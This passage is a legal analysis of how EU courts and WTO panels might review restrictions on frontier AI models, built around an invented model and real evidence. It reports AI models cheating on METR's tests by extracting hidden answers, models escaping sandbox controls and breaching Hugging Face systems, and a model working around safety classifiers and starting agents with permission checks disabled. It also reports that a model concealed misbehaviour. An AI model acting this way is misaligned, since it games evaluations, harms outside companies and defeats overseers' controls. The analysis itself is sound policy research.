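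The main proceedings are slow. The titanium dioxide case took roughly five years from the companies' challenge to the final ruling in August 2025. Stripchat sued about three months after its designation (Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*), then waited more than two and a half years for the lower court's judgment alone.

The General Court can rule faster. It dismissed ByteDance's challenge to TikTok's designation as a gatekeeper in July 2024, eight months after the company sued. But ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, and by October 2026 the case had only reached the advocate general's opinion. For an AI model, a ruling after eight months might come soon enough to matter, but three years would probably be too long.

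The wait for a ruling gives providers a reason to settle. Under Article 93, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Many providers may prefer this to a lawsuit over a model they will have replaced before the judgment. The courts might then hear few disputes about AI risk, and could go years without reviewing how the Commission interprets "serious and substantiated concern".

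## Which WTO rules would cover a restriction on a frontier AI model?

The deferential test from the 2008 hormones ruling applies under the SPS Agreement, which covers pests, diseases and unsafe food. A restriction on an AI model would almost certainly fall under other WTO agreements, none of which requires a risk assessment. Which one applies depends partly on whether customers download the model or use it on the developer's servers. No WTO panel is known to have ruled on such a restriction, so the closest guidance comes from disputes about asbestos, old tyres, cigarette packets and goods crossing Russia.

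### Why the SPS Agreement probably doesn't apply

Annex A(1) of the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* has a closed list of risks. A measure falls under the agreement only if it protects a country's territory against one of these:

- risks to animals or plants from pests, diseases, or organisms that carry or cause disease
- risks to people or animals from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food, drink or animal feed
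- risks to people from pests, or from diseases carried by animals, plants or their products
- other damage from pests

A model that helps criminals break into hospital computers creates none of these risks. A computer virus is not an organism.

Biological risks are harder to classify. If a regulator restricted a model for fear that it would help someone engineer a virus that spreads from person to person, the third category probably wouldn't cover the restriction, because animals or plants would not be carrying the disease. An engineered wheat fungus fits better, since the government could say that it restricted the model to protect plants from disease. In 2006, a WTO panel read the list broadly in a dispute over genetically modified crops and accepted that a modified plant could count as a pest if it grew where nobody wanted it. But that plant could spread on its own, whereas people would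 have to make several decisions before a model led to a fungus.

If a measure falls outside the SPS Agreement, the government doesn't need a risk assessment. But it also can't rely on Article 5.7, which covers provisional measures, or on the four-step test that protects a regulator's own assessment.

The country restricting the model could still argue that panels should review science under the health exception in Article XX(b) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in the same spirit as under the SPS Agreement. According to its preamble, the SPS Agreement elaborates older GATT rules, in particular Article XX(b). The exporting country could reply that governments negotiated special rules for food and pests and chose not to extend them to anything else.

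### Is a model a good or a service?

If a customer in Berlin goes online to use a model running on a server in Virginia, that looks like a service supplied across a border, which the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers. A robot with a model inside it is a good, so the GATT applies, as does the TBT Agreement, which covers technical regulations and standards for products.

Downloadable weights are harder to classify as a good or a service. They resemble software on a disc because the customer can run them without the developer's help, but nothing tangible crosses the border. WTO members have had a work programme on electronic commerce since 1998 but have not agreed how to classify downloaded files.

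*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that generative AI cannot generally be classified as goods, and treats it as a service. In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (2026), 고, a Korean trade official, describes AI as both a good and a service. He points out that the TBT Agreement was designed for tangible products that stay the same, while AI keeps changing.

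A complainant may be able to invoke both the GATT and the GATS, because WTO tribunals have accepted since a 1997 dispute over bananas that one measure can fall under both. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models whether developers offer them through an interface or as downloads, so a government challenging a restriction under the Act would probably invoke both agreements. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds potential conflicts with the GATS and the TBT Agreement in the Act's bans on certain AI systems, which are separate from its rules on frontier models.

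| Rule | Where it would matter most | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| TBT Article 2.2 | Requirements for devices containing a model, and for weights if they count as products | The complainant must show that the requirement restricts trade more than necessary |
| GATT Article XX(b) | Bans on such products | The complainant must show a breach of another GATT rule; the government must then show that the ban is necessary to protect life or health |
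| GATS Article XIV | Models offered through an interface | The complainant must show a breach of another GATS rule; the government must then justify it on one of the listed grounds |
| Security exceptions | Goods and services | The government must show that one of the listed circumstances existed and identify the security interest it was protecting |

### Technical rules for products

The TBT Agreement's main test applies to "technical regulations", which are mandatory rules about a product's characteristics or how it is made. If a model is a product, a rule that every model on sale must refuse to write malware could qualify, but an order withdrawing one named model might not. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body suggested that a ban on asbestos fibres alone might not have been a technical regulation. It treated the French decree banning asbestos as one because the decree also regulated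 products containing the fibres.

Article 2.2 forbids technical regulations that are "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective". A panel must also consider the risks of not meeting that objective, and scientific and technical information is relevant to those risks. The article lists national security, health and safety as legitimate objectives, but the list is open, so a government could add the protection of computer networks. In its 2012 report on American country-of-origin labels for meat, the WTO Appellate Body considered in turn whether the labels restricted trade, what their objective was, whether that objective was legitimate, and whether the labels were more restrictive than necessary.

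*Australia–Tobacco Plain Packaging* shows what evidence can satisfy Article 2.2. In 2012 Australia became the first country to require cigarettes to be sold in drab packets without logos, so it relied on experiments and surveys about how smokers and young people responded to different packets. By the time the panel reported in 2018, both sides had also submitted statistical analyses of smoking rates and cigarette sales. Larger graphic warnings were introduced at the same time as plain packets, which made it hard to separate their effects. The panel nevertheless found that the packaging rules contributed to reducing smoking, and the Appellate Body upheld that conclusion in 2020.

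A regulator can therefore act before it has real-world results, but it should expect a panel to look closely at its studies. Article 11 requires an objective assessment under every WTO agreement, but in the hormones case the panel had a government's risk assessment to review. Article 2.2 doesn't require a risk assessment, so a panel must decide for itself how much a measure contributes to its objective. The tobacco panel spent much of its report comparing the two sides' studies, which is closer to deciding the facts afresh than the 2008 ruling would allow for a risk assessment.

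### Asbestos, tyres and the health exception

France banned asbestos because it causes cancer. Canada, a major exporter, argued that people could use one kind, chrysotile, safely in cement products. Under Article XX(b), France had to show that the ban was necessary to protect human life or health, but it did not have to quantify the risk.

The Appellate Body held in paragraph 178 that a government may rely in good faith on a scientific opinion that is "divergent, but qualified and respected". It had already said much the same about food safety in *EC–Hormones*, so this part of the 2008 test carries over best.

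France didn't need to rely on a minority opinion, though, because all four of the panel's scientific experts agreed that chrysotile was dangerous. A regulator can therefore quote the ruling in support of using minority science, but the ruling doesn't show how a panel would treat a ban that depended on it. The panel also found for itself that chrysotile posed a risk, and the Appellate Body accepted this as part of the panel's job. A panel reviewing an AI ban under Article XX(b) might likewise have to decide whether the danger exists, which the 2008 ruling forbids panels from doing in SPS cases.

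*Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007) matters more for predictions. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which wear out sooner than new ones. Discarded tyres collect water where mosquitoes that spread dengue and other diseases breed, and they give off toxic smoke when they burn. Brazil could not measure how many illnesses the ban would prevent. The Appellate Body held in paragraph 151 that a government may use numerical projections, or reasoning from tested hypotheses supported by sufficient evidence, to show that its measure contributes to its aim. It recognised that the results of some policies, such as those against climate change, appear only with time.

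A government restricting a model could make the same kind of argument. It might have tests showing that the model finds software flaws, evidence that criminals exploit such flaws, and reasons to think that they would use this model if they could. Each step would need support, which could be harder to provide than it was for tyres because some of the feared uses of AI have never happened, while mosquitoes were already known to breed in tyres.

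Brazil still lost, because it let in retreaded tyres from its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc and its courts had allowed imports of used tyres for retreading. The opening words of Article XX prohibit a government from applying an otherwise justified measure in an arbitrary or discriminatory way. An EU ban on an American model would run into the same problem if a French model with the same abilities stayed on sale.

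Article XX(b) also covers only life and health. An attack on a hospital's computers threatens both, but theft from a bank doesn't. A government worried about financial crime could more easily defend a restriction under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, which has an open list of objectives, or under the GATS.

### Models offered through an interface

Many obligations under GATS, the WTO's agreement on services, including those on market access, apply only to sectors that a country has listed in its schedule of commitments. If the EU has opened "computer services" to foreign suppliers, the United States would argue that this covers answering questions with a model. The EU might reply that its negotiators in the 1990s had nothing like this in mind. That argument would probably fail, because WTO panels have used a principle of "technological neutrality", which Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue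 or Political Statements?*, traces to *US–Gambling* (2005).

In that case, Antigua challenged American laws against online gambling. The Appellate Body treated a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero, which broke the American commitment on market access. A ban on serving a particular AI model might not count as a zero quota, since other models could still enter the market. The main issue would then be whether foreign suppliers were treated equally.

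If a restriction breaches the GATS, Article XIV allows the government to justify it as necessary to protect life or health, or to maintain public order. The government can invoke public order only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Widespread attacks on banks or power grids would presumably meet that condition, but a small increase in fraudulent emails might not. Article XIV also covers measures that enforce otherwise lawful rules on safety, fraud and privacy.

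The GATS tests for necessity are similar to those under the GATT, and tribunals have applied reasoning from one agreement to the other. The rule on minority science would therefore probably also apply to health risks under the GATS. How it would apply to public order is less clear, because the experts might be police officers or network engineers, and fewer scientists could judge whether a view is respectable.

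### What counts as a less restrictive alternative?

Whichever agreement applies, the exporting government will probably argue that a milder measure would have worked. Under the SPS Agreement, the alternative must be "significantly" less restrictive to trade. The TBT Agreement omits "significantly", so a smaller reduction in trade restriction might be enough.

The rules also differ in how they compare a measure with its alternatives. Under TBT Article 2.2, panels look at how much the challenged measure actually contributes to its objective, whereas under the GATT and GATS exceptions, an alternative must let the government achieve its chosen level of protection.

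Suppose a government bans a hosted model to stop hackers from using it, but many get around the ban, so it prevents only 60% of the attacks. Suppose also that the exporting country proposes identity checks and filters that would prevent 70%. Under the TBT Agreement, if it applied, the checks and filters would look like the better measure. Under the GATS, the government could answer that it wants no such attacks, so 70% isn't enough. But because its own ban prevents fewer attacks than the proposal would, a panel would have reason to doubt that zero attacks was really its chosen level of protection.

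Under the GATT and GATS exceptions, the complainant names the alternatives, and the government must then show why they are not adequate. An alternative is not reasonably available if it exists only in theory, for example because it would be prohibitively expensive or technically too difficult. In the tyres case, the Appellate Body also refused to treat measures that Brazil was already using, such as collecting waste tyres, as alternatives. It reasoned that replacing one part of a comprehensive policy with another would weaken the whole policy. A government that already requires safety tests could similarly argue that those tests support its restriction and don't replace it.

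An exporting country can point to several realistic alternatives to banning a hosted model, because the developer can block dangerous requests, check who its customers are and withdraw a feature overnight. There are fewer such alternatives for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot get the weights back once people have copied them, and users can often train away the safeguards.

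In *EC–Asbestos*, Canada proposed "controlled use" instead of France's ban, with workers following strict safety procedures when handling asbestos. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this was not a reasonable alternative, because there were doubts about how well it worked and France wanted to stop the spread of the risk altogether. The panel had doubted that builders and people doing home repairs would follow the procedures. Anonymous users of downloaded weights seem even less likely to follow safety procedures for a model.

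### Can a government just invoke national security?

Article XXI of the GATT and Article XIV bis of the GATS let a government take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must fall into one of a few categories, such as measures on military supplies or measures taken during war "or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that no panel may second-guess a government that invokes these exceptions.

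In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel disagreed and held that it must decide objectively whether an emergency existed. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking and diverting Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Ordinary political or economic differences between governments are not enough.

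Russia passed this test easily, given its conflict with Ukraine since 2014. The panel largely left the rest to Russia, but required it to state its security interests in good faith and required a plausible connection between those interests and the measure. The further an emergency is from war, the more specific the government must be about the interests at stake.

For a government that meets the first condition, this test is far more deferential than the scientific tests. The government would not have to prove that a model was dangerous, only that it could plausibly think so. But many risks that worry AI regulators, such as accidents and ordinary crime, have nothing to do with an emergency between states. A restriction on a rival country's model during a cyber campaign linked to an armed conflict would be more likely to qualify. General rivalry over technology probably would not be enough.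 In 2022, panels rejected an American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency of the required gravity.

A government can also cite national security as an ordinary objective under TBT Article 2.2, even when there is no emergency. India told the TBT Committee that its telecommunications rules fell outside the agreement because they concerned national security. Lachmann records that the United States replied in 2011 that the agreement lists national security among its legitimate objectives. A government relying on this objective would still have to restrict trade no more than necessary.

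### What have WTO members said about AI rules?

Governments usually raise objections to each other's technical rules in the TBT Committee long before anyone files a case. Lachmann counted 47 such "specific trade concerns" about digital products by the summer of 2025, including 25 raised since 2020. China had raised 14 of the 16 directed at the EU. None of the digital concerns he studied had become a formal dispute.

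China's concern about the EU's AI Act is the most relevant. China first raised eight points, including objections to the penalties and to a definition of AI systems that it considered too broad. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The definition stayed broad, and China eventually stopped asking for a change. Lachmann concludes that the EU was willing to explain its law but not to take suggestions. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, a working paper he quotes about the committee, found "no deep discussions on the merits or proposal of technical solutions".

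These exchanges contain little about frontier models because they began in 2022 with the Commission's original proposal, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models. They do suggest that the EU is no longer likely to argue that AI falls entirely outside the TBT Agreement. Lachmann finds that governments used to make such objections to digital concerns but have not done so recently. In 2003, for example, South Korea said that its standard for mobile internet software belonged under the GATS. But a government that doesn't raise this objection in a committee can still raise it before a panel.

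In 2025 the committee turned to standards, holding a session on critical and emerging technologies in November. Bahamas Trade Info's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025) reports that the committee prepared the session at a meeting on 2 October. Business and Maritime West Africa reports that it was one of eight thematic sessions that year and covered AI and semiconductors. Standards could matter in a dispute because the TBT Agreement generally requires governments to base their rules on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A regulator with an unusual safety test would have to explain why it did not use the international one.

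The closest argument reported in 2026 came in May, when China told the WTO that a proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act risked breaking WTO rules (Feng 2026, *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*). The draft would let the EU designate certain countries as cybersecurity risks. At the Council for Trade in Services, China objected to what it called "non-technical risks" in 18 sectors, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group. An AI restriction based on a developer's nationality would probably provoke the same objection, since a panel would find it much harder to test a claim about whom a developer might obey than to test what a model does.

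### Would a ruling bind anyone?

The answer depends on which WTO member brings the case and against whom. In April 2026, members failed for the 96th time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, and the United States doubted that even a reformed dispute system would be viable (Third World Network). Seun, in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, writes that dispute settlement had been reduced to a "footnote" at the ministerial conference in Cameroon a month earlier. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years.

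Some governments have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its participants agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, whose awards bind them. Ministers from 34 participants, including the EU, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, signed the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), a statement dated 28 March. The United States, India and South Korea are not among the signatories.

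*Appeals after the Appellate Body* calls the resulting system "segmented". If China challenged an EU restriction on a Chinese model, the case could end in a binding award. The EU and China have already used the arrangement in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped companies from enforcing telecommunications patents abroad, and in July 2025 the arbitrators ruled largely for the EU.

Suppose the United States challenged an EU restriction on an American model. Unless the two governments had agreed beforehand to arbitrate or not to appeal, whichever side lost before the panel could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. The ruling would then bind neither government. The remaining pressure would be political, although a 2021 EU regulation also lets the EU retaliate when an opponent blocks a ruling this way.

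A government could also challenge a restriction under a trade agreement outside the WTO, as in the sandeel dispute that the EU and the UK took to arbitration. The text of that agreement would determine how closely the arbitrators examined the evidence.

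## Would contested evidence of frontier AI risk survive either test?

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 the European Commission orders an American developer to stop offering its newest model, Kestrel, in the EU except to customers the Commission has approved. The developer sues in the EU courts in Luxembourg, and the United States brings a case at the WTO. Kestrel and its developer are invented, but nearly all the evidence the Commission could cite is real. The Commission could argue that Kestrel helps people make biological weapons, that it can do dangerous work on its own, or that the developer could lose control of it.

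Every outcome below is a prediction, because there is no reported EU or WTO ruling on evidence like this. The WTO predictions are less certain because the four steps from the 2008 hormones ruling apply to the SPS Agreement, which probably wouldn't cover Kestrel. This section uses them by analogy, assuming that a panel applying another agreement would review science in a similar way. If the panel instead decided for itself whether the danger exists, as it might under the GATT's health exception, the Commission would probably do worse.

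### What happened when novices tried to make a virus

By early 2025, AI models could answer many laboratory questions better than biologists. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. A high score on such questions does not show that someone using the model could grow a virus.

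*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps with the physical work. In a Massachusetts laboratory, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, working out the methods for themselves. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without (6.6%).

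The developer would lead its case with this result. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so they should have been more useful to an attacker than a product that has them.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, though. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, by Hong and colleagues' calculation. In a later analysis, they pooled all five tasks in the study and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled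 them. They also warned that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk.

Studies of computer-based work suggest the opposite. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The Commission could infer that people will get more out of the models as they learn to use them, and the developer could answer that this hasn't happened yet.

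### A decision that leaves out the trial

Suppose the Commission restricts Kestrel because of the computer-based results and the developer's system card, the document describing its tests of a new model, and never mentions the laboratory trial in its decision.

An EU court would probably annul the Commission's decision. The trial had been public for nine months, and it was a more direct test of the Commission's concern than any computer test could be. The judges would only have to decide whether the Commission had considered the relevant evidence, not whether AI helps novices. At the hearing, the Commission's lawyers might argue that Kestrel is far better than the models in the trial. They might well be right, but the Commission would have needed to give that explanation in its decision.

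Under the borrowed WTO steps, the omission would weaken the Commission's case but might not defeat it. A panel would doubt the coherence of reasoning that left out the most direct experiment. But if another government had weighed the trial and still found a serious risk, the Commission could probably rely on that government's assessment during the dispute, as the hormones rulings allow for food.

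### A decision that explains why newer models differ

The Commission would do much better to quote the null result and argue that it no longer describes the models on the market. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published on 6 November, is a good source for this argument. It presents a reanalysis of the trial by the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND.

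In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17 before assembling them in the laboratory. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 people in the AI group used a wrong combination of fragments in their last attempts, and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 people could have succeeded in the hands-on part, and 12 of them (41%) produced the correct DNA. Clumsy laboratory work had looked like the main obstacle because the trial's records showed that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right fragments, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues partly blame bad advice from the AI models, and found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

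The developer's experts would object that the 29 may have been the most careful participants, in which case the others would not have matched their success rate even with good advice. Everyone in the recount also had AI, so it can't show by itself how much AI added. Nobody is known to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, and Rodriguez and colleagues claim only that future studies "could find greater uplift".

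The system card would supply evidence about Kestrel itself. Suppose it contained the same findings as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, but held that view "with some uncertainty".

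An EU court would probably uphold a decision based on this file. The Commission would have addressed the best contrary evidence and given reasons that a judge can follow: the trial used older models, too few people finished, and newer models avoid some of the errors. The developer's own assessment would support the conclusion. *Pfizer* suggests that the Commission could act before anyone had run the definitive experiment. However, if the Commission had made the same decision in October, it could not have defended that decision in Luxembourg with the November reanalysis.

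A good lawyer for the developer would challenge the inference that better advice leads to more weapons. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps mainly with research and planning, while an attacker must also assemble the DNA, grow the organism, stabilise it, test it and release it. If a plan has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole plan has less than a 1% chance of working.

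That is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will soon produce many amateur bioterrorists. But small gains at each step also multiply. If AI raised the chance of success at each step from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing the whole plan would more than triple, from 0.8% to 2.8%. Olvera would reply that AI doesn't help much with most of the steps. The trial gives some support to both arguments, since the AI group got further at 21 of 22 monitored stages but did not finish more often. An EU court would probably leave this disagreement to the Commission, because a small chance of an epidemic can be unacceptable even when most attempts would fail.

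The filters give the developer a better argument. Anthropic tested what its model could do without them, but the version on general sale blocks many dangerous biology requests. If Kestrel has similar filters, the Commission must explain why they aren't enough. It could cite the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But those participants used older models, so the Commission would need to test Kestrel's own filters. If it ignored the filters, it would again be leaving out a relevant factor.

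At the WTO, the filters would matter most when the panel asked whether the results sufficiently warrant the restriction. The Commission should pass the earlier steps, since it would have reputable studies and coherent reasons. The United States would argue that the evidence justifies blocking dangerous biology but not keeping most customers from using Kestrel to write software. A panel might well agree unless the Commission had shown that people can get around the filters.

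### Eleven hours or more than 270?

The Commission might instead argue that Kestrel can carry out long projects without supervision, including research that would make AI systems more powerful. METR usually measures this with the 50% time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs.

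In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
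|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

When METR discarded the attempts, it was left with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

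Suppose METR had got the same results for Kestrel, and the Commission's decision stated that Kestrel can complete projects of more than 270 hours without mentioning the other figures. The developer should easily win a challenge to that decision. The omission would resemble the one in the titanium dioxide case, because the Commission would have relied on one of the source's three scoring rules without showing that it had considered the other two.

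The 11.3-hour figure is the lowest and comes from METR's standard method, but that might not protect the Commission in court. The committee on titanium dioxide also used a standard value, and it lost. How to score cheating depends on what the Commission wants to know. Counting it as failure makes sense if the question is whether Kestrel is a good programmer. But if the Commission fears that Kestrel will break rules to reach a goal, finding the hidden answer may be the ability it should worry about. Either choice could be lawful if the Commission explained it, and an EU court would not choose between them.

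Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026. The developer would also ask why the Commission, relying on that figure, had restricted Kestrel but not models with similar scores. If any of those models were European, the United States would allege discrimination too.

A panel that borrowed the WTO steps, as refined in *Australia–Apples*, would check METR's measurement only for rigour but examine the Commission's choice of figure more closely.

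The restriction might fail even if the Commission explained its choice. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, partly because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far beyond existing models. If the Commission cited METR's figures but reached the opposite conclusion about Kestrel, it would need evidence of similar quality to explain the difference, and none of the three figures would provide it. The figures measure success at software tasks, so the Commission would also have to show how that ability leads to harm.

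The Commission's best argument would be that Kestrel should not go on general sale until somebody can measure what it can do. Nobody can do so now, partly because Kestrel exploits flaws in the tests. This argument has some force, but it treats the lack of a reliable measurement as if it were evidence of danger, and *Pfizer* requires supporting data. EU judges would probably annul a near-ban on this ground. A WTO panel cannot annul a measure, but it would probably find against the near-ban at the reasoning step. Both would be more likely to accept an order for new tests that are harder to cheat.

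### Does the Hugging Face incident make loss of control more than hypothetical?

Evidence that developers might lose control of AI models used to consist mostly of arguments and laboratory demonstrations. In July 2026 there was a real incident during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, when its models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The models then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers that would help them pass a benchmark called ExploitGym.

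Whether the danger is still "purely hypothetical" depends on how the Commission describes it. AI models have now escaped a test and attacked an outside company without instructions to do so. But no AI system is known to have escaped its developer permanently or caused a catastrophe. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* similarly finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, and calls that risk serious but prospective.

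The Commission could use the July incident much as the institutions used the rat experiment in *Pfizer*, to prove one step in a causal chain whose later steps nobody has observed. The chain is longer here, and its last steps are much less well understood than antibiotic resistance was. Even so, an EU court would probably accept that the risk of models evading controls and damaging other people's systems is more than conjecture, though it might not accept the same about the risk of human extinction.

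The developer could argue that the incident was mainly a security failure. OpenAI said the models were only trying to solve the test, and a Hugging Face employee told *Fortune* that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. On this view, the remedy is better laboratory security, which the Commission could achieve without restricting any product.

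The Commission could answer with OpenAI's own conclusion. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning the models did not act as their developer intended. It also reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. The absence of malice isn't much comfort, because a breached company suffers the same damage whatever the software was trying to achieve.

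### Evidence about the wrong model

A bigger obstacle is that the incident did not involve Kestrel. Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, notes that an internal research model drove most of the activity and that OpenAI never intended to release it. The model was running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails it uses in its products would have identified the incident as unsafe.

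A study of one company's internal model with its safeguards turned down is weak evidence about another company's product, for the same reason that the EC's general cancer studies were weak evidence in the first hormones case. The Commission could strengthen the evidence by showing that the two models were trained in similar ways, or by testing whether Kestrel's guardrails would have stopped the same behaviour. OpenAI's claim about its guardrails comes from the product's own developer, but the Commission would need more than suspicion to reject it.

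The best evidence would be misbehaviour by Kestrel itself, which its system card might report. Anthropic said in September that its monitoring had detected rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it starting other agents with permission checks disabled. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low-severity.

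According to Anthropic, the cases its monitoring caught made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to complete users' tasks, not to pursue a goal of its own. The developer would stress how rare such cases are, but the error in Australia's "negligible" apple risks shows that the number of times an event could happen also matters. At a rate of 0.01%, 100 million responses (an invented figure) would include 10,000 cases. The Commission would then have to estimate how many of those could harm anyone, which might be very few.

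Anthropic's ratings have also changed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, recorded that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk. On 1 September it assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from its newer model as "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The change modestly supports the Commission, since a developer has good reasons not to raise its own product's risk rating, though Kestrel's developer would point out that the rating is still "low".

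If the Commission's file had only the July incident and general arguments about loss of control, an EU court would probably annul the restriction because too little of the evidence concerned Kestrel. If the file also had documented misbehaviour by Kestrel and tests showing that its guardrails can fail, the case would be close. The Commission would have a better chance with a narrower order, perhaps one that required closer monitoring and limited what Kestrel can do without human approval. A WTO panel using the borrowed steps would probably accept the incident reports as a legitimate scientific basis, but reject the conclusion about Kestrel unless the Commission had shown how those reports supported it.

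### Are forecasts and expert arguments evidence?

The Commission might try to fill the gaps with expert opinion. The laboratory trial provides a rare check on the accuracy of such opinion. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Hong and colleagues report that forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, a gain of 15 percentage points. The AI group finished slightly behind the internet group.

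One miss is a reason to treat forecasts as supporting evidence, but not to dismiss them, especially in a trial with so few successes. A survey that reports a 5% chance of catastrophe without giving reasons would have the same weakness as the unexplained probabilities in the apples case. Forecasts about loss of control are even harder to assess, because the events may be years away and nobody can yet score the forecasts. An EU court or WTO panel would probably not uphold a restriction that depended on forecasts alone.

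Arguments about deceptive models raise a different difficulty, because a drop in observed misbehaviour could be a reason for more concern. METR thought that GPT-5.6 Sol had some undesirable tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour, but found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported them. It also said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

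METR's reasoning makes sense, but it would be dangerous for a regulator to adopt carelessly. If the Commission treated Kestrel's misbehaviour as a sign of danger and its good behaviour as a sign of concealment, the developer could never produce evidence in its own defence, and judges would probably see the Commission's reasoning as conjecture. The Commission should therefore say in advance what would reassure it, such as good behaviour in tests known to catch models trained to hide something.

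### Who is a respected and qualified source?

Much of this evidence comes from developers, from testers who need developers' permission to access the models, or from preprints, which have not yet been peer-reviewed. If only independent, peer-reviewed studies counted, the Commission would have very little to cite.

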